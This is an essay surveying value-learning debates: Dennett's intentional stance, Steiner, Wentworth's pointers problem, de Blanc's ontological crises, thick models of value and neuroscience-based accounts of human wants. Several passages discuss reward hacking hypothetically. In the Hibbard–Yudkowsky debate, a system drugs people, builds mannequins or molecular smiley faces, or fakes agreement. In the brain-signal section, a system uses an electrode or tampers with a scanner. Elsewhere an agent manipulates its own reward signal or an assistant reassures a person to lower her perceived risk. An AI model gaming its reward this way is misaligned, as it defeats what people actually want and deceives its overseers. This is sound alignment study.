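Every day, people work out what their friends want without looking at anyone's brain. Several philosophers and AI researchers think this works because wants exist only at the psychological level of description. On this view, a finer-grained model could predict a person's every movement and still contain nothing that corresponds to what she wants.

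### Desires as real patterns

Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's use of this idea. He argued that Martian physicists who could track every particle on Wall Street could predict closing share prices without thinking of anyone as having beliefs. Perhaps, then, people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

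In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict how a broker's fingers will move as he orders shares without seeing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Pylyshyn's pedestrian example illustrates the same point. Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after a man phones a woman to say he is bringing his boss to dinner and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same answer only after calculating, among much else, how the driver avoids a collision five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

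In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of it. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and the errors takes fewer, because an efficient code for the errors needs about 420 bits if a tenth of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, this description is no shorter than the list, so the pattern is no longer real by Dennett's test.

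Beliefs and desires pass this test easily. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at her, but nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from there to her muscles. Describing a system by its beliefs and desires helps even when its physics is simple. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a single rule, an observer can see every cell and predict the grid without error. But a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess. An observer who recognised this could guess the next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

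*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* presents the objection that whether someone is a believer still seems to depend on the observer, since a person is a believer for us but not for a scientist who has no use for the idea. Dennett answers that the pattern in the person's behaviour is there whether or not anyone uses it. If he is right, desires are real, but a learner that only has to predict behaviour may not need to find them. A commenter on *Humans aren't agents* argues that people have to take the intentional stance to predict behaviour as complicated as the invention of physics, but that an AI might not have to.

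The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a way of explaining behaviour so much better than beliefs and desires that people would stop using those concepts, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agrees that a sufficiently detailed neural description would explain more of the variation in behaviour, including some of what psychology treats as noise. But he doubts the gain would be worth the extra work, and calls Churchland's expectation a hunch. His argument supports keeping desires among the model's variables, but it also allows brain data as an input.

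Dennett's view also has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone trying to help. Two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well over the years, and each treats his own misses as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. Dennett thinks both could be describing real patterns, with no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires she really has. Even her suicide wouldn't necessarily settle it, since Brown has been wrong before, for instance about what she would order at dinner. The details of the moments before her death would favour Brown, but Dennett regards them as below the level at which either man was working. But an assistant would have to decide whether to call for help, and a neural warning sign would be useful for that even if it didn't settle how to interpret her whole life.

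In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the intentional stance is insufficient for AI alignment. A reply conceded that the stance isn't enough to make the case for AI risk, but maintained that it clarifies what else researchers need to know, namely what about a system's mechanics makes an intentional description hold up in new situations. The exchange was about AI systems, but models of people also have to hold up in new situations.

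### Who chooses the level

Charlie Steiner applies Dennett's idea to value learning, which means building AI systems that learn what people want. In *The AI is the model*, he argues that the collection of atoms we call a human has no one true utility function, and that there is no one true level of abstraction at which to look for one. An AI's most predictive model of the world, which he calls its native ontology, might not contain people at all. To represent Steiner's desire to go to the gym, the AI needs a coarser model that contains Steiner, the gym and the act of going there, because the desire isn't for a particular state of its native ontology.

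A model that describes a person in coarse terms also needs coarse terms for the things she deals with. In *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, Steiner considers someone who wants to eat a strawberry. To her, the strawberry is something to get hold of and eat. Even the best available physical model, which would cover the strawberry's biochemistry, wouldn't describe it that way, and adding a rule that one object in the model has desires wouldn't change this. The AI therefore has to model her surroundings in terms of what she can do with them. These terms vary from person to person. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may see ways around it.

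Steiner doubts that training for accuracy would produce such a model, because it leads back to the native ontology. Training for accuracy on a limited computing budget might produce some coarse model of people, but many coarse models could do about equally well. People's own theories of psychology have also changed over history. He concludes that the AI needs information from people about how they understand one another. In *Goodhart*, he adds that choosing a model should look like learning how people want to be modelled.

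The obvious objection is that this is circular, because an AI has to interpret what the smoker says to find out how she wants to be modelled, and that already requires a model of her. Steiner admits that his proposal is self-referential and considers that acceptable. He thinks people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without having a deep justification. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes a more general version of the difficulty, that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

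A circular procedure can still improve a model, but two learners that start from different models may never agree. Suppose one assistant's initial model counts the smoker's considered statements as evidence of what she wants. It asks how she would like to be understood, she tells it to give her wish to quit more weight than her cravings, and it does. Another assistant's initial model counts only purchases. It gets the same answer, treats it as irrelevant, and keeps ordering cigarettes. Each model is stable by its own standards. Most people would reject the second, but rejecting it requires the normative assumption that what people say about themselves matters.

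Steiner's view also raises the question of how an AI could fail to serve what people want if there is no fact about what they want. He replies that researchers can compare different sets of inferred values, and can still object when an AI models people in ways they dislike or resolves conflicts between models badly. He also wants an AI to be cautious about creating situations so unusual that the idea of a human preference no longer makes sense. This gives designers some guidance, but it doesn't tell them what to do when two acceptable models of the smoker give different answers about tonight's cigarette.

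### Too fine and too coarse

A model of someone's preferences can be too detailed or too coarse. One that is too detailed might represent a man as wanting to raise his left arm by two centimetres on 7 May 2022 while standing in a particular place. Such a model can fit everything he did by giving each act its own preference, so none of his acts counts as a mistake, but it doesn't help predict what he will want on 8 May. A model that is too coarse might represent people as wanting only to maximise money. Most of what they do, such as feeding a cat or phoning their mothers, then looks irrational.

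Missing detail can also create contradictions. Someone who travels from Berlin to Hamburg, then to Munich and then back to Berlin might seem to have circular preferences, preferring each city to the one before. The contradiction disappears if the model includes the dates, because being in Berlin on Monday and being there on Friday are different options.

One way to choose a level of detail is to use mistakes that people already recognise, such as scope neglect, the tendency to value a benefit without much regard to its size. Suppose a man would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and the same $80 to save 200,000. Perhaps he wants to save as many birds as possible and is misjudging, since he is offering 4 cents a bird in one case and 0.04 cents in the other. Or perhaps he wants the pleasure of having helped at a modest price, in which case he is rational. The second interpretation fits his behaviour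 better, and a brain scan that detected the pleasure might make it fit better still.

People widely regard scope neglect as an error in how their brains carry out their values, much as a programmer would treat a browser's departure from the web standard as a bug rather than a reason to change the standard. A learner could therefore fit models at many levels of detail and reject any so detailed that they no longer represent recognised biases as errors.

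Somebody has to write the list of biases this method depends on. The donor might insist, after thinking it over, that he gives for the pleasure of it and sees nothing wrong with that. Defenders of the method can answer that under Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, a learner must already make some normative assumption, and that a public list of errors is easier to inspect and argue about than most such assumptions. But people who agree that scope neglect is a bias may still disagree about smoking, which some attribute to bias and others see as a pleasure they endorse on reflection.

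### Values that point at the world

A model that contains gyms and strawberries still has to connect them to the world it makes predictions about. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he represents a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise E[*u*(*X*)], the expected utility of the variables *X* in that model. Most of these variables are latent: she infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent, since her eyes receive only light.

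Her utility depends on the actual values of these variables, not on her estimates of them. Suppose the smoker assigns a utility of −100 to having a tumour and thinks there is a 5% chance that she has one, which contributes −5 to her expected utility. An assistant could change that to −1 by showing her reassuring articles until her estimate fell to 1%, but if she has a tumour, it would still be there. Wentworth's own example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank worlds low when they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

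People's choices reveal little about many of their values. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers her actions will never affect, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* observes that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate. Finer physical data wouldn't solve the problem either. Wentworth imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts her model of the world will predict badly, but an AI with a better model will find nothing in it that her value refers to. He accepts that what people value depends in principle on the low-level state of the world, but people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

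Wentworth's argument supports taking a model's variables from the psychological level, because "healthy lungs" is the smoker's concept and wouldn't appear in any list of molecules. It doesn't show that psychological data are enough as inputs, because whether she has a tumour is a fact about her body, and on Wentworth's account that fact is what she cares about.

A reviewer of the post objects that people have no fixed model of the world, because they learn. The reviewer proposes representing a person's values with a loose outline of the world and a reward function *r* defined on it. Any more detailed theory the person later adopted would include a map *ι* from its states to the outline, so the reward of a detailed state *s* would be *r*(*ι*(*s*)). The person's values could then survive many changes of belief. The proposal still requires an outline loose enough to fit whatever the person might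 learn, and someone whose values concern ghosts may not have one.

### When the model changes

The same reviewer notes that Wentworth's problem closely resembles one in de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc considers an agent that replaces its model of the world. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't fundamental, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. The agent can't plan until it resolves this ontological crisis.

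De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old vocabulary and score the result. If φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*, the new utility is

U₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) U₀(*t*)

A computer program searches for translations between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would expect.

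The example is easy because both models contain a right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle position a utility of 0.503, though nothing about the corridor shows that the middle is half as good. A similar difficulty arises if neuroscientists replace the smoker's "wanting a cigarette" with separate variables for craving, habit and planning. The translation has to divide the old want among them, and a method that compares only predictions can't establish how much each one matters.

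De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, because those don't change when its model does. But a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world, and the agent might manipulate it. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. That research would be about psychology, even if a discovery in physics or neuroscience caused the change.

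### Values as concepts in language

If values depend on people's own concepts, language is an obvious place to look for them. One proposal is that human values are largely linguistic concepts. On this view, the brain learns a general model of the world, much of it through language, and the systems that learn from reward operate on the concepts in that model. This would explain how someone can work for justice, which is neither a sensation nor a biological reward like food. Language models learn many of the same concepts from text, so an AI might find human values there without scanning anyone's brain. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which doesn't imply that language is sufficient.

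Critics of the proposal answer that older drives, such as the drive for status, remain active in modern adults, and that bodily signals still influence what people learn to want. The part of the mind that produces explanations may also keep track of social rules. An AI that learned from it could pick up whichever values spread most easily in conversation.

Defenders reply that the drives mostly work through concepts. People seek status by living up to the standards around them, so the same drive produces very different behaviour in different societies. Defenders also use "linguistic" loosely, for abstract concepts that language shapes, and don't require people to be able to put every value into words. This explains why a model of human behaviour needs such concepts, but not why a stated value should prevail when it conflicts with a drive. Many people say they would like their plans to control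 their impulses, but others would rather be more spontaneous, and defenders are unsure whether their proposal would survive reflection.

### Reasons instead of preferences

Many AI developers train systems on what people prefer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are the wrong unit. A ranking can show that someone put her career ahead of her relationships, but not whether she did so from ambition or under pressure from others. It also doesn't distinguish values from impulses, addictions and passing fashions, and it leaves out people's reasons. If a smoker wants to be healthy so that she can be there for her children, a treatment that kept her away from them for years might defeat the purpose, and an assistant that knew only that she ranked health highly would miss this.

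Edelman and colleagues add that every attempt to repair preferences, for instance by setting aside choices made under addiction, relies on an outside judgement about what counts as addiction or full information. They also argue that nobody can elicit preferences effectively without a theory of value, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. Even describing lives by just 20 yes-or-no features gives about a million different lives and 550 billion pairs to compare. At ten seconds a pair, asking about all of them would take 174,000 years. An interviewer who assumed that each feature adds a fixed amount to a life's value would need only 20 numbers, but that assumption is already a substantial claim about what makes lives good.

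Their alternative is what they call thick models of value. These limit what can count as a value but leave open which values anyone should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people write. One version treats values as attentional policies, which are roughly rules about what to pay attention to when choosing.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried out a related idea in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are the non-instrumental criteria people use when choosing. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy reflects something she cares about for its own sake. In their procedure, a chatbot interviews people about a specific situation and writes each person's criteria on a "values card".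 Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in that situation. These judgments form a moral graph, in which each link runs from one card to another that participants considered wiser in a given context.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. One card's criterion was whether the adviser could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another's was whether the adviser could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. These criteria are easier to combine than "pro-choice" and obedience to a religious leader, since an adviser could follow both. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values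 from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had designated the women as experts.

These figures measure whether people accepted the procedure, not whether following the graph would make anyone's life go better. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. A chatbot that interviews people and writes up their answers could also influence what they say they value. The best reply is that acceptance matters in its own right when people disagree about abortion and no neutral measure of the right answer exists. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what was important to them, but the interview could have produced that clarity by changing their values as well as by uncovering them.

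Thick models are often criticized on the grounds that their designers build in the values they hope to find. Edelman and colleagues want such models to separate legitimate values, like love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions, so someone has to decide which is which. They answer that preference-based methods make similar assumptions implicitly, and that their own limits apply to the form of a value, not its content. The first answer is convincing, but it shows only that no method can be neutral, not that these particular limits are right. They also describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far. If the smoker explains that she smokes in the evenings to keep a lonely friend company, a thick model could record friendship as her value and smoking as a means to it. Whether that is correct depends on her real reasons for smoking, and she could be wrong about them.

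## Arguments that brain, body or physical detail is needed

If people can be wrong about their own reasons, a model might do better to start from their feelings, which often show in their faces and voices. Hibbard (2001) proposed building AI systems on this basis in *Super-intelligent Machines*. Critics replied that a powerful system could produce the signs of happiness without the happiness, which gives designers a reason to look for a target inside the brain or body.

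### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that laws for machines would always be ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines as their reward. The more powerful machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness. Hibbard warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

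Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in 2003 that a machine could satisfy the reward with a happiness drug, which he called "euphoride", or by replacing people with quintillions of tiny mannequins. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would plan for the long term, and that its model of the world would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivates him, but he has never concluded that he should drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

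Better recognition of happy people would prevent a machine from making the mannequins, but not from handing out the drug. A machine that makes mannequins misclassifies them as happy people. A machine that hands out the drug may make no such error, since the people smiling are real and may feel wonderful.

The argument resumed in 2006, after Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which wouldn't make this mistake. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones.

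Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Two draft papers* that more computing power doesn't correct a reward learned from the wrong examples. He told the story of an army neural network that learned from its training photographs to detect cloudy days instead of tanks. A network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. Hibbard's machine can't make molecular smiley faces while it is weak, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, the vast number of smiles it could produce far outweighs people's frowns. Even if the machine understood what its designers had meant, it would still pursue the reward they had given it.

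Hibbard had by then revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since a machine that can manufacture smiles can presumably manufacture agreement too.

Hibbard was right that a network can tell the two kinds of face apart, but that doesn't settle which should count. A smile on a badly burned face should count, even though it also looks unlike most of the training examples. Image classifiers also make mistakes that no person would. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) shows one that confidently labels a chihuahua a microwave after a change to the picture too small for people to notice. The paper reports that larger models resist such changes better, but that the improvement is far smaller than researchers had hoped. These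 mistakes support Yudkowsky's worry about what a system finds when it searches for the highest score, though they don't show that a future recogniser must fail in the same way.

### Moving the target into the brain

Suppose designers replace the smile detector with a scanner that measures a brain signal associated with pleasure. The scanner reads 40 when the smoker spends a quiet evening alone, 60 when she is with friends, 70 just after a cigarette and 100 when a current runs through an electrode in her brain. A system that maximises the reading will choose the electrode. It could also tamper with the scanner or grow dishes of neurons that produce the signal, the neural equivalent of the mannequins.

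Hedonists might say the electrode is good for her if the signal really is pleasure. Nozick's experience machine is an objection to that view of welfare, not to the measurement. But the signal might reflect wanting, which experimenters have separated from liking. The electrode would then leave her with a stronger craving and no more enjoyment. A signal that tracks pleasure in everyday life may also stop tracking it under direct stimulation, so researchers would have to test it under stimulation before trusting it as a target.

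The form of the reward might offer some protection. Mineault and colleagues note that many natural rewards are homeostatic. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person until she has drunk enough. A system whose model included such limits would have less reason to supply one thing without end. But an electrode might bypass these limits if it acts on the circuit downstream of the point where the brain registers that she has had enough.

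*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on the signal. The system would judge its own actions, as well as their results, by the person's present values. If the smoker would object to having her brain rewritten, the system must not do it, even if she would be pleased afterwards. The safeguard is only as reliable as the system's model of what she would object to, which is psychological information. Moving the target into the brain deals with the original mannequins, but it doesn't specify which ways of raising the signal are acceptable.

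### Values as learned predictions of reward

Kaj Sotala aims to define human values by their role in the brain's learning. He thinks a model that treats preferences as black boxes leaves out too much. In a task called Less Is More, children are shown a tray of two treats and a tray of five, and they receive the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so they get two. Their choices alone suggest that they want fewer treats.

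Black-box preferences also give no guidance when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. A learner with information only about landowners' preference for unlimited control couldn't have predicted how little they would lose, because that depended on why they wanted the control.

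Sotala's definition of human values relies on the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward and value. A reward is what the learner receives now, while the value of a situation is the total reward it can expect from there on. If a cigarette gives the smoker a reward of 1 and she discounts by 0.9 at each step, the café where she always smokes has a value of 0.9 and the street leading to it 0.81. Sotala suggests that the brain groups situations with similar prospects of reward under one concept, and that the concept acquires a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which he calls affect. He defines human values as concepts of this kind that people have come to care about for their own sake. They can outlast the reward that first made them attractive.

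Some of his evidence comes from a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented two screens similarly if they had a similar value, even when they looked different. People's fears also spread as his theory predicts. Someone afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any situation that might lead to an invitation to one. Other theories of learning could explain these cases too.

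An AI that used the definition would first list what rewards a particular person, including food, company, moral approval and a sense of competence. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. This doesn't necessarily require a brain scan. In one study Sotala cites, the feelings that high-school students associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. His account therefore changes which variables the model contains more than what data it takes in.

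People who steadily pursue something for its own sake, even though the thought of it stirs no feeling in them, would be evidence against the account. Sotala concedes that his framework wouldn't have predicted a related finding, that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. He also says the framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. He gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, a normative assumption that he presents as a conjecture. This would discount a smoker's cravings, as many people would wish, but it might also discount a father's determination to get up at night for a crying baby.

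Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an adult's learned values are too complicated to decipher directly, so he looks for the simpler machinery that trains them. On his account, which Mineault and colleagues summarise, the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which he estimates is roughly 96% of the brain, includes the neocortex and builds up its content during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the innate drives, especially those behind altruism and other social instincts, then edit them and build them into AI systems.

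This programme needs detailed research on brains, but it would produce a general theory, not a scan of each user. The theory might explain why almost everyone finds approval rewarding, but it wouldn't show whose approval the smoker cares about. Two people with the same drives can learn different values from different lives, so a model of her would still need her history.

Byrnes's account would be hard to defend if much of the neocortex's content were innate, or if nobody could trace social instincts to a manageable set of inherited circuits. Recent atlases of brain cells show that most of the diversity in cell types is below the cortex, as one would expect if many inherited circuits lie there. This supports the account only weakly, because a list of cell types doesn't show what the circuits reward.

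### Drives shared with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they draw on affective neuroscience, which links emotions in humans and other animals to brain circuits. They use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The panic or grief system, for example, causes distress when a young animal loses contact with its caregiver. Researchers associate this system with brain regions including the anterior cingulate, but have had more trouble locating the play system.

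Sarma and Hay want an AI to start from these systems and refine its model by watching people. They describe a household robot that knows the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that already expected mammals like us to form attachments would need fewer examples to learn this, and might make fewer terrible mistakes while learning.

Such a starting point also helps with Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed explanations, which observation alone can't make less likely. If comparative biology makes it a million times more plausible that parents hate losing their children than that they enjoy it, the learner can practically ignore the reversed explanation. But it is still a normative assumption that these systems indicate what is good for people, and few of us would want an assistant to promote rage as readily as care.

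Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, revise the division by adding a layer of reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way, which covers storytelling, gift giving and loyalty to a group. They also want to link the study of values to simulations of simple animals: a worm with 302 neurons, a fruit fly with about 100,000 and a zebrafish with about ten million. Researchers could then test whether simulated animals are prone to something like addiction, though they would learn very little about gift giving from even a perfect simulation of a worm. The simulations would need wiring diagrams, measurements of single neurons and models of the animals' bodies.

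Sarma and Hay suggest a test of their main idea. Once the technology allows, researchers could infer goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals, then compare the two sets. If they had little in common, the shared core would look doubtful. A close match would be less informative, because people tend to film and post animals that remind them of themselves.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that the studies behind innate emotional systems may rest on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. On the rival view, people construct their emotions mostly through social inference. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, acknowledge the dispute and propose that researchers replicate the key findings before anyone designs an AI around them. If the rival view is right, "fear" may not refer to the same thing in every person, let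 alone in every mammal, and a learner built on the seven systems would start with a mistaken model of human emotion.

### Three ways to infer what the brain optimises

Engineers train a neural network to reduce a quantity called its loss function. Mineault and colleagues assess three ways to find the brain's equivalent.

One way to look for the brain's training objective is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which best predicts recorded activity in the brains of people or animals that see, hear or do the same things. If networks trained on one objective clearly predicted the recordings best, that objective would be a good candidate for the brain's own, but this hasn't happened. On nine sets of recordings from the visual system, the scores of new models barely changed in six years. In another experiment, a network that predicts the next word and a network that translates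 German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains respond to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English and can't have been translating from German, so a network can evidently predict brain activity without sharing the brain's objective.

Mineault and colleagues think the existing models may be too similar, and the scores too noisy and insensitive, to tell objectives apart. They recommend stimuli chosen to make rival models disagree. If very different objectives still fit equally well with those stimuli, researchers should stop using this method to identify the brain's goals, even if it remains useful for studying vision or language.

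Another way is to work backwards from the brain's reward signals. The prediction error in Zhu's model can be rearranged to give the reward:

rₜ = δₜ + V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)

A fully expected reward produces no error, so someone who looked only at the errors would conclude that the smoker gets nothing from a cigarette she expects. The formula corrects this by adding back V(sₜ), the value she expected. To use the formula, researchers need recordings of dopamine neurons deep in the brain and a separate estimate of V. They need a record of her internal state too, because rewards vary with hunger, thirst and age. Dopamine neurons also don't all carry the same signal.

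Perfect recordings of the errors would still leave some reward functions indistinguishable. Take the earlier example of a smoker who gives next year half the weight of this year, and compare a harm of 1 today with a harm of 2 next year. If her brain has learned to expect the harm, today's error is −1 − V(sₜ) in both cases:

−1 + 0.5 × 0 − V(sₜ) = 0 + 0.5 × (−2) − V(sₜ)

Next year's error is 0 in both cases, but an assistant with a different discount factor would give different advice about the two harms. To tell the two harms apart, researchers would have to measure the expectations as well as the errors.

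Songbirds provide the best evidence that this approach can work for learned standards as well as for food and drink. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and practises until it can reproduce it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. Few researchers have tried anything comparable in humans, or used reward signals to improve inverse reinforcement learning. If adding those signals didn't help predict people's choices in new situations, that would count against the approach.

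The remaining way is to catalogue drives that evolved long ago, such as hunger, thirst and parental care, which overlaps with Byrnes's proposal. The catalogue would need maps of neural wiring, genetic studies and records of behaviour in many species, and most of the necessary tools exist only for flies and mice. Scientists understand the circuits for food fairly well but those for affection and social recognition poorly, although the social ones probably matter more to how well a human life goes. The catalogue would do little to help model people if the circuits that matter work differently in humans.

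Mineault and colleagues don't recommend copying everything they might find, and would leave out aggression and the pursuit of power, for example. Choosing what to leave out would require another normative assumption.

### Valence as the input to decisions

A related proposal is that designers should model the source of people's preferences directly, instead of studying the preferences themselves. On this view, something in the brain produces decisions, and preferences are regularities that an observer later finds in many of them. A person's values are whatever goes into the decisions, and the best candidate is valence, here meaning a signal that the brain uses to rate options. This signal may be tied to reducing prediction errors, and it may differ from how pleasant something feels. Supporters argue that designers need to model the source because a powerful AI will exploit any gap between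 what they measure and what they care about.

Steiner accepts that the brain plausibly rates most decisions on a single scale. He objects that this scale is part of the brain's mechanism, while the values an AI should learn belong to the coarser level at which we describe people as wanting things. Suppose two smokers' brains both rate going outside for a cigarette at +3, one because she wants the nicotine and the other because she will meet a friend there. An assistant ought to treat them differently, but their ratings are the same. A fuller neural model could record what each +3 is attached to, but it would then contain concepts such as friendship, which is close to what Steiner wanted.

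The source of something can also be harder to model than the thing itself. Evolution produced human nature, for example, but studying a neighbour is a better way to predict their behaviour than studying evolution.

The proposal would be much less appealing if food, safety and company competed for control of behaviour without a common scale. It would also be weaker if experimenters could change people's decisions without changing the supposed valence signal. If valence meant pleasure, the separation of wanting from liking would already be strong evidence against the proposal, because people sometimes choose things they don't enjoy.

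### Interests the brain does not represent

The human body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and acidity within narrow ranges, and people are mostly unaware of it. Some people take this to mean that the body has interests of its own. A thermostat has a goal in the limited sense that it keeps a room at a set temperature, and the liver, the gut and the body's defences against cancer have goals in the same sense. An AI could not learn most of these interests by asking people, so to serve them it would need medical records, sensors and a good deal of evolutionary biology.

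Bodily detail matters when a self-driving car can't avoid a crash, because a professor might want it to protect her eyes and hands, while a dancer might put her knees and ankles first. It also matters when a girl with anorexia tells her AI assistant that she is overweight and shouldn't eat. Her heart rhythm is becoming dangerous, and an assistant that knows only what she says could help her starve.

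These cases are a strong argument for giving the model bodily inputs, but not for treating organs as having interests apart from the person's. The dancer's knees matter because she wants to dance. Starvation is bad for the girl on all three main theories of welfare, because it will cause her pain, keep her from getting most of what she wants and ruin her health. The argument's supporters also accept that an assistant might side with a terminally ill patient who is in agony and wants to die, although his heart and lungs still work to keep him alive. Something other than the body's regulation must then determine what is good for him. Natural selection shaped that regulation for survival and reproduction, whether or not the result was good for the individual.

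Whether a liver's set points count as interests is a question about value, so no observation could settle it. The claim that a model needs bodily data is easier to test. Researchers could give one assistant a person's words and choices, give another her medical data as well, and compare how many harms each foresees that she later says she would have wanted to avoid. If the second assistant did no better across a wide range of conditions, bodily data would look unnecessary, but it seems likely to do better when the person has an undiscovered tumour.

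### Valence as a physical property

On the most fine-grained view, valence, or pleasantness, is a physical property of brain states, much as temperature is a physical property of a gas. If so, a good enough instrument could measure it without asking people how they feel, but it would have to record brain states in far more detail than fMRI does.

The case for including brain, body or physical detail starts from the failure of other accounts of pleasure. Some scientists have described pleasure by its function, for instance as the brain's way of marking value or guiding learning, but experimenters can separate liking from both wanting and learning. Others have looked for pleasure in particular brain regions, but nobody yet knows what makes a region a pleasure centre, and activity in some of these regions causes aversion when an animal feels threatened. The usual methods may also be too weak.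 When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely, they found interesting patterns but no meaningful account of how it processes information.

Functionalists think that a state is pleasant because of its role in the whole system, whatever the system is made of. They can accept all of this evidence. If liking is separate from wanting, then pleasure has a more specific role than people had assumed. The microprocessor study is also a problem for the physical view, because its techniques failed to reveal an organisation that was certainly there. We could lack a functional account of pleasure for the same reason.

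A particular physical measure would fail if people's reports of pleasantness changed reliably while the measure stayed the same. Its defenders could say the reports were wrong, but they would need reports to calibrate the measure. The dispute with functionalism is harder to settle. Suppose two people had the same functional organisation but one felt worse. That person couldn't report feeling worse, because reporting it would be a functional difference. So experiments can rule out particular measures without showing which view is right. Both sides could still use a measure that matched people's reports, at least for humans.

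### What a detailed model could cost

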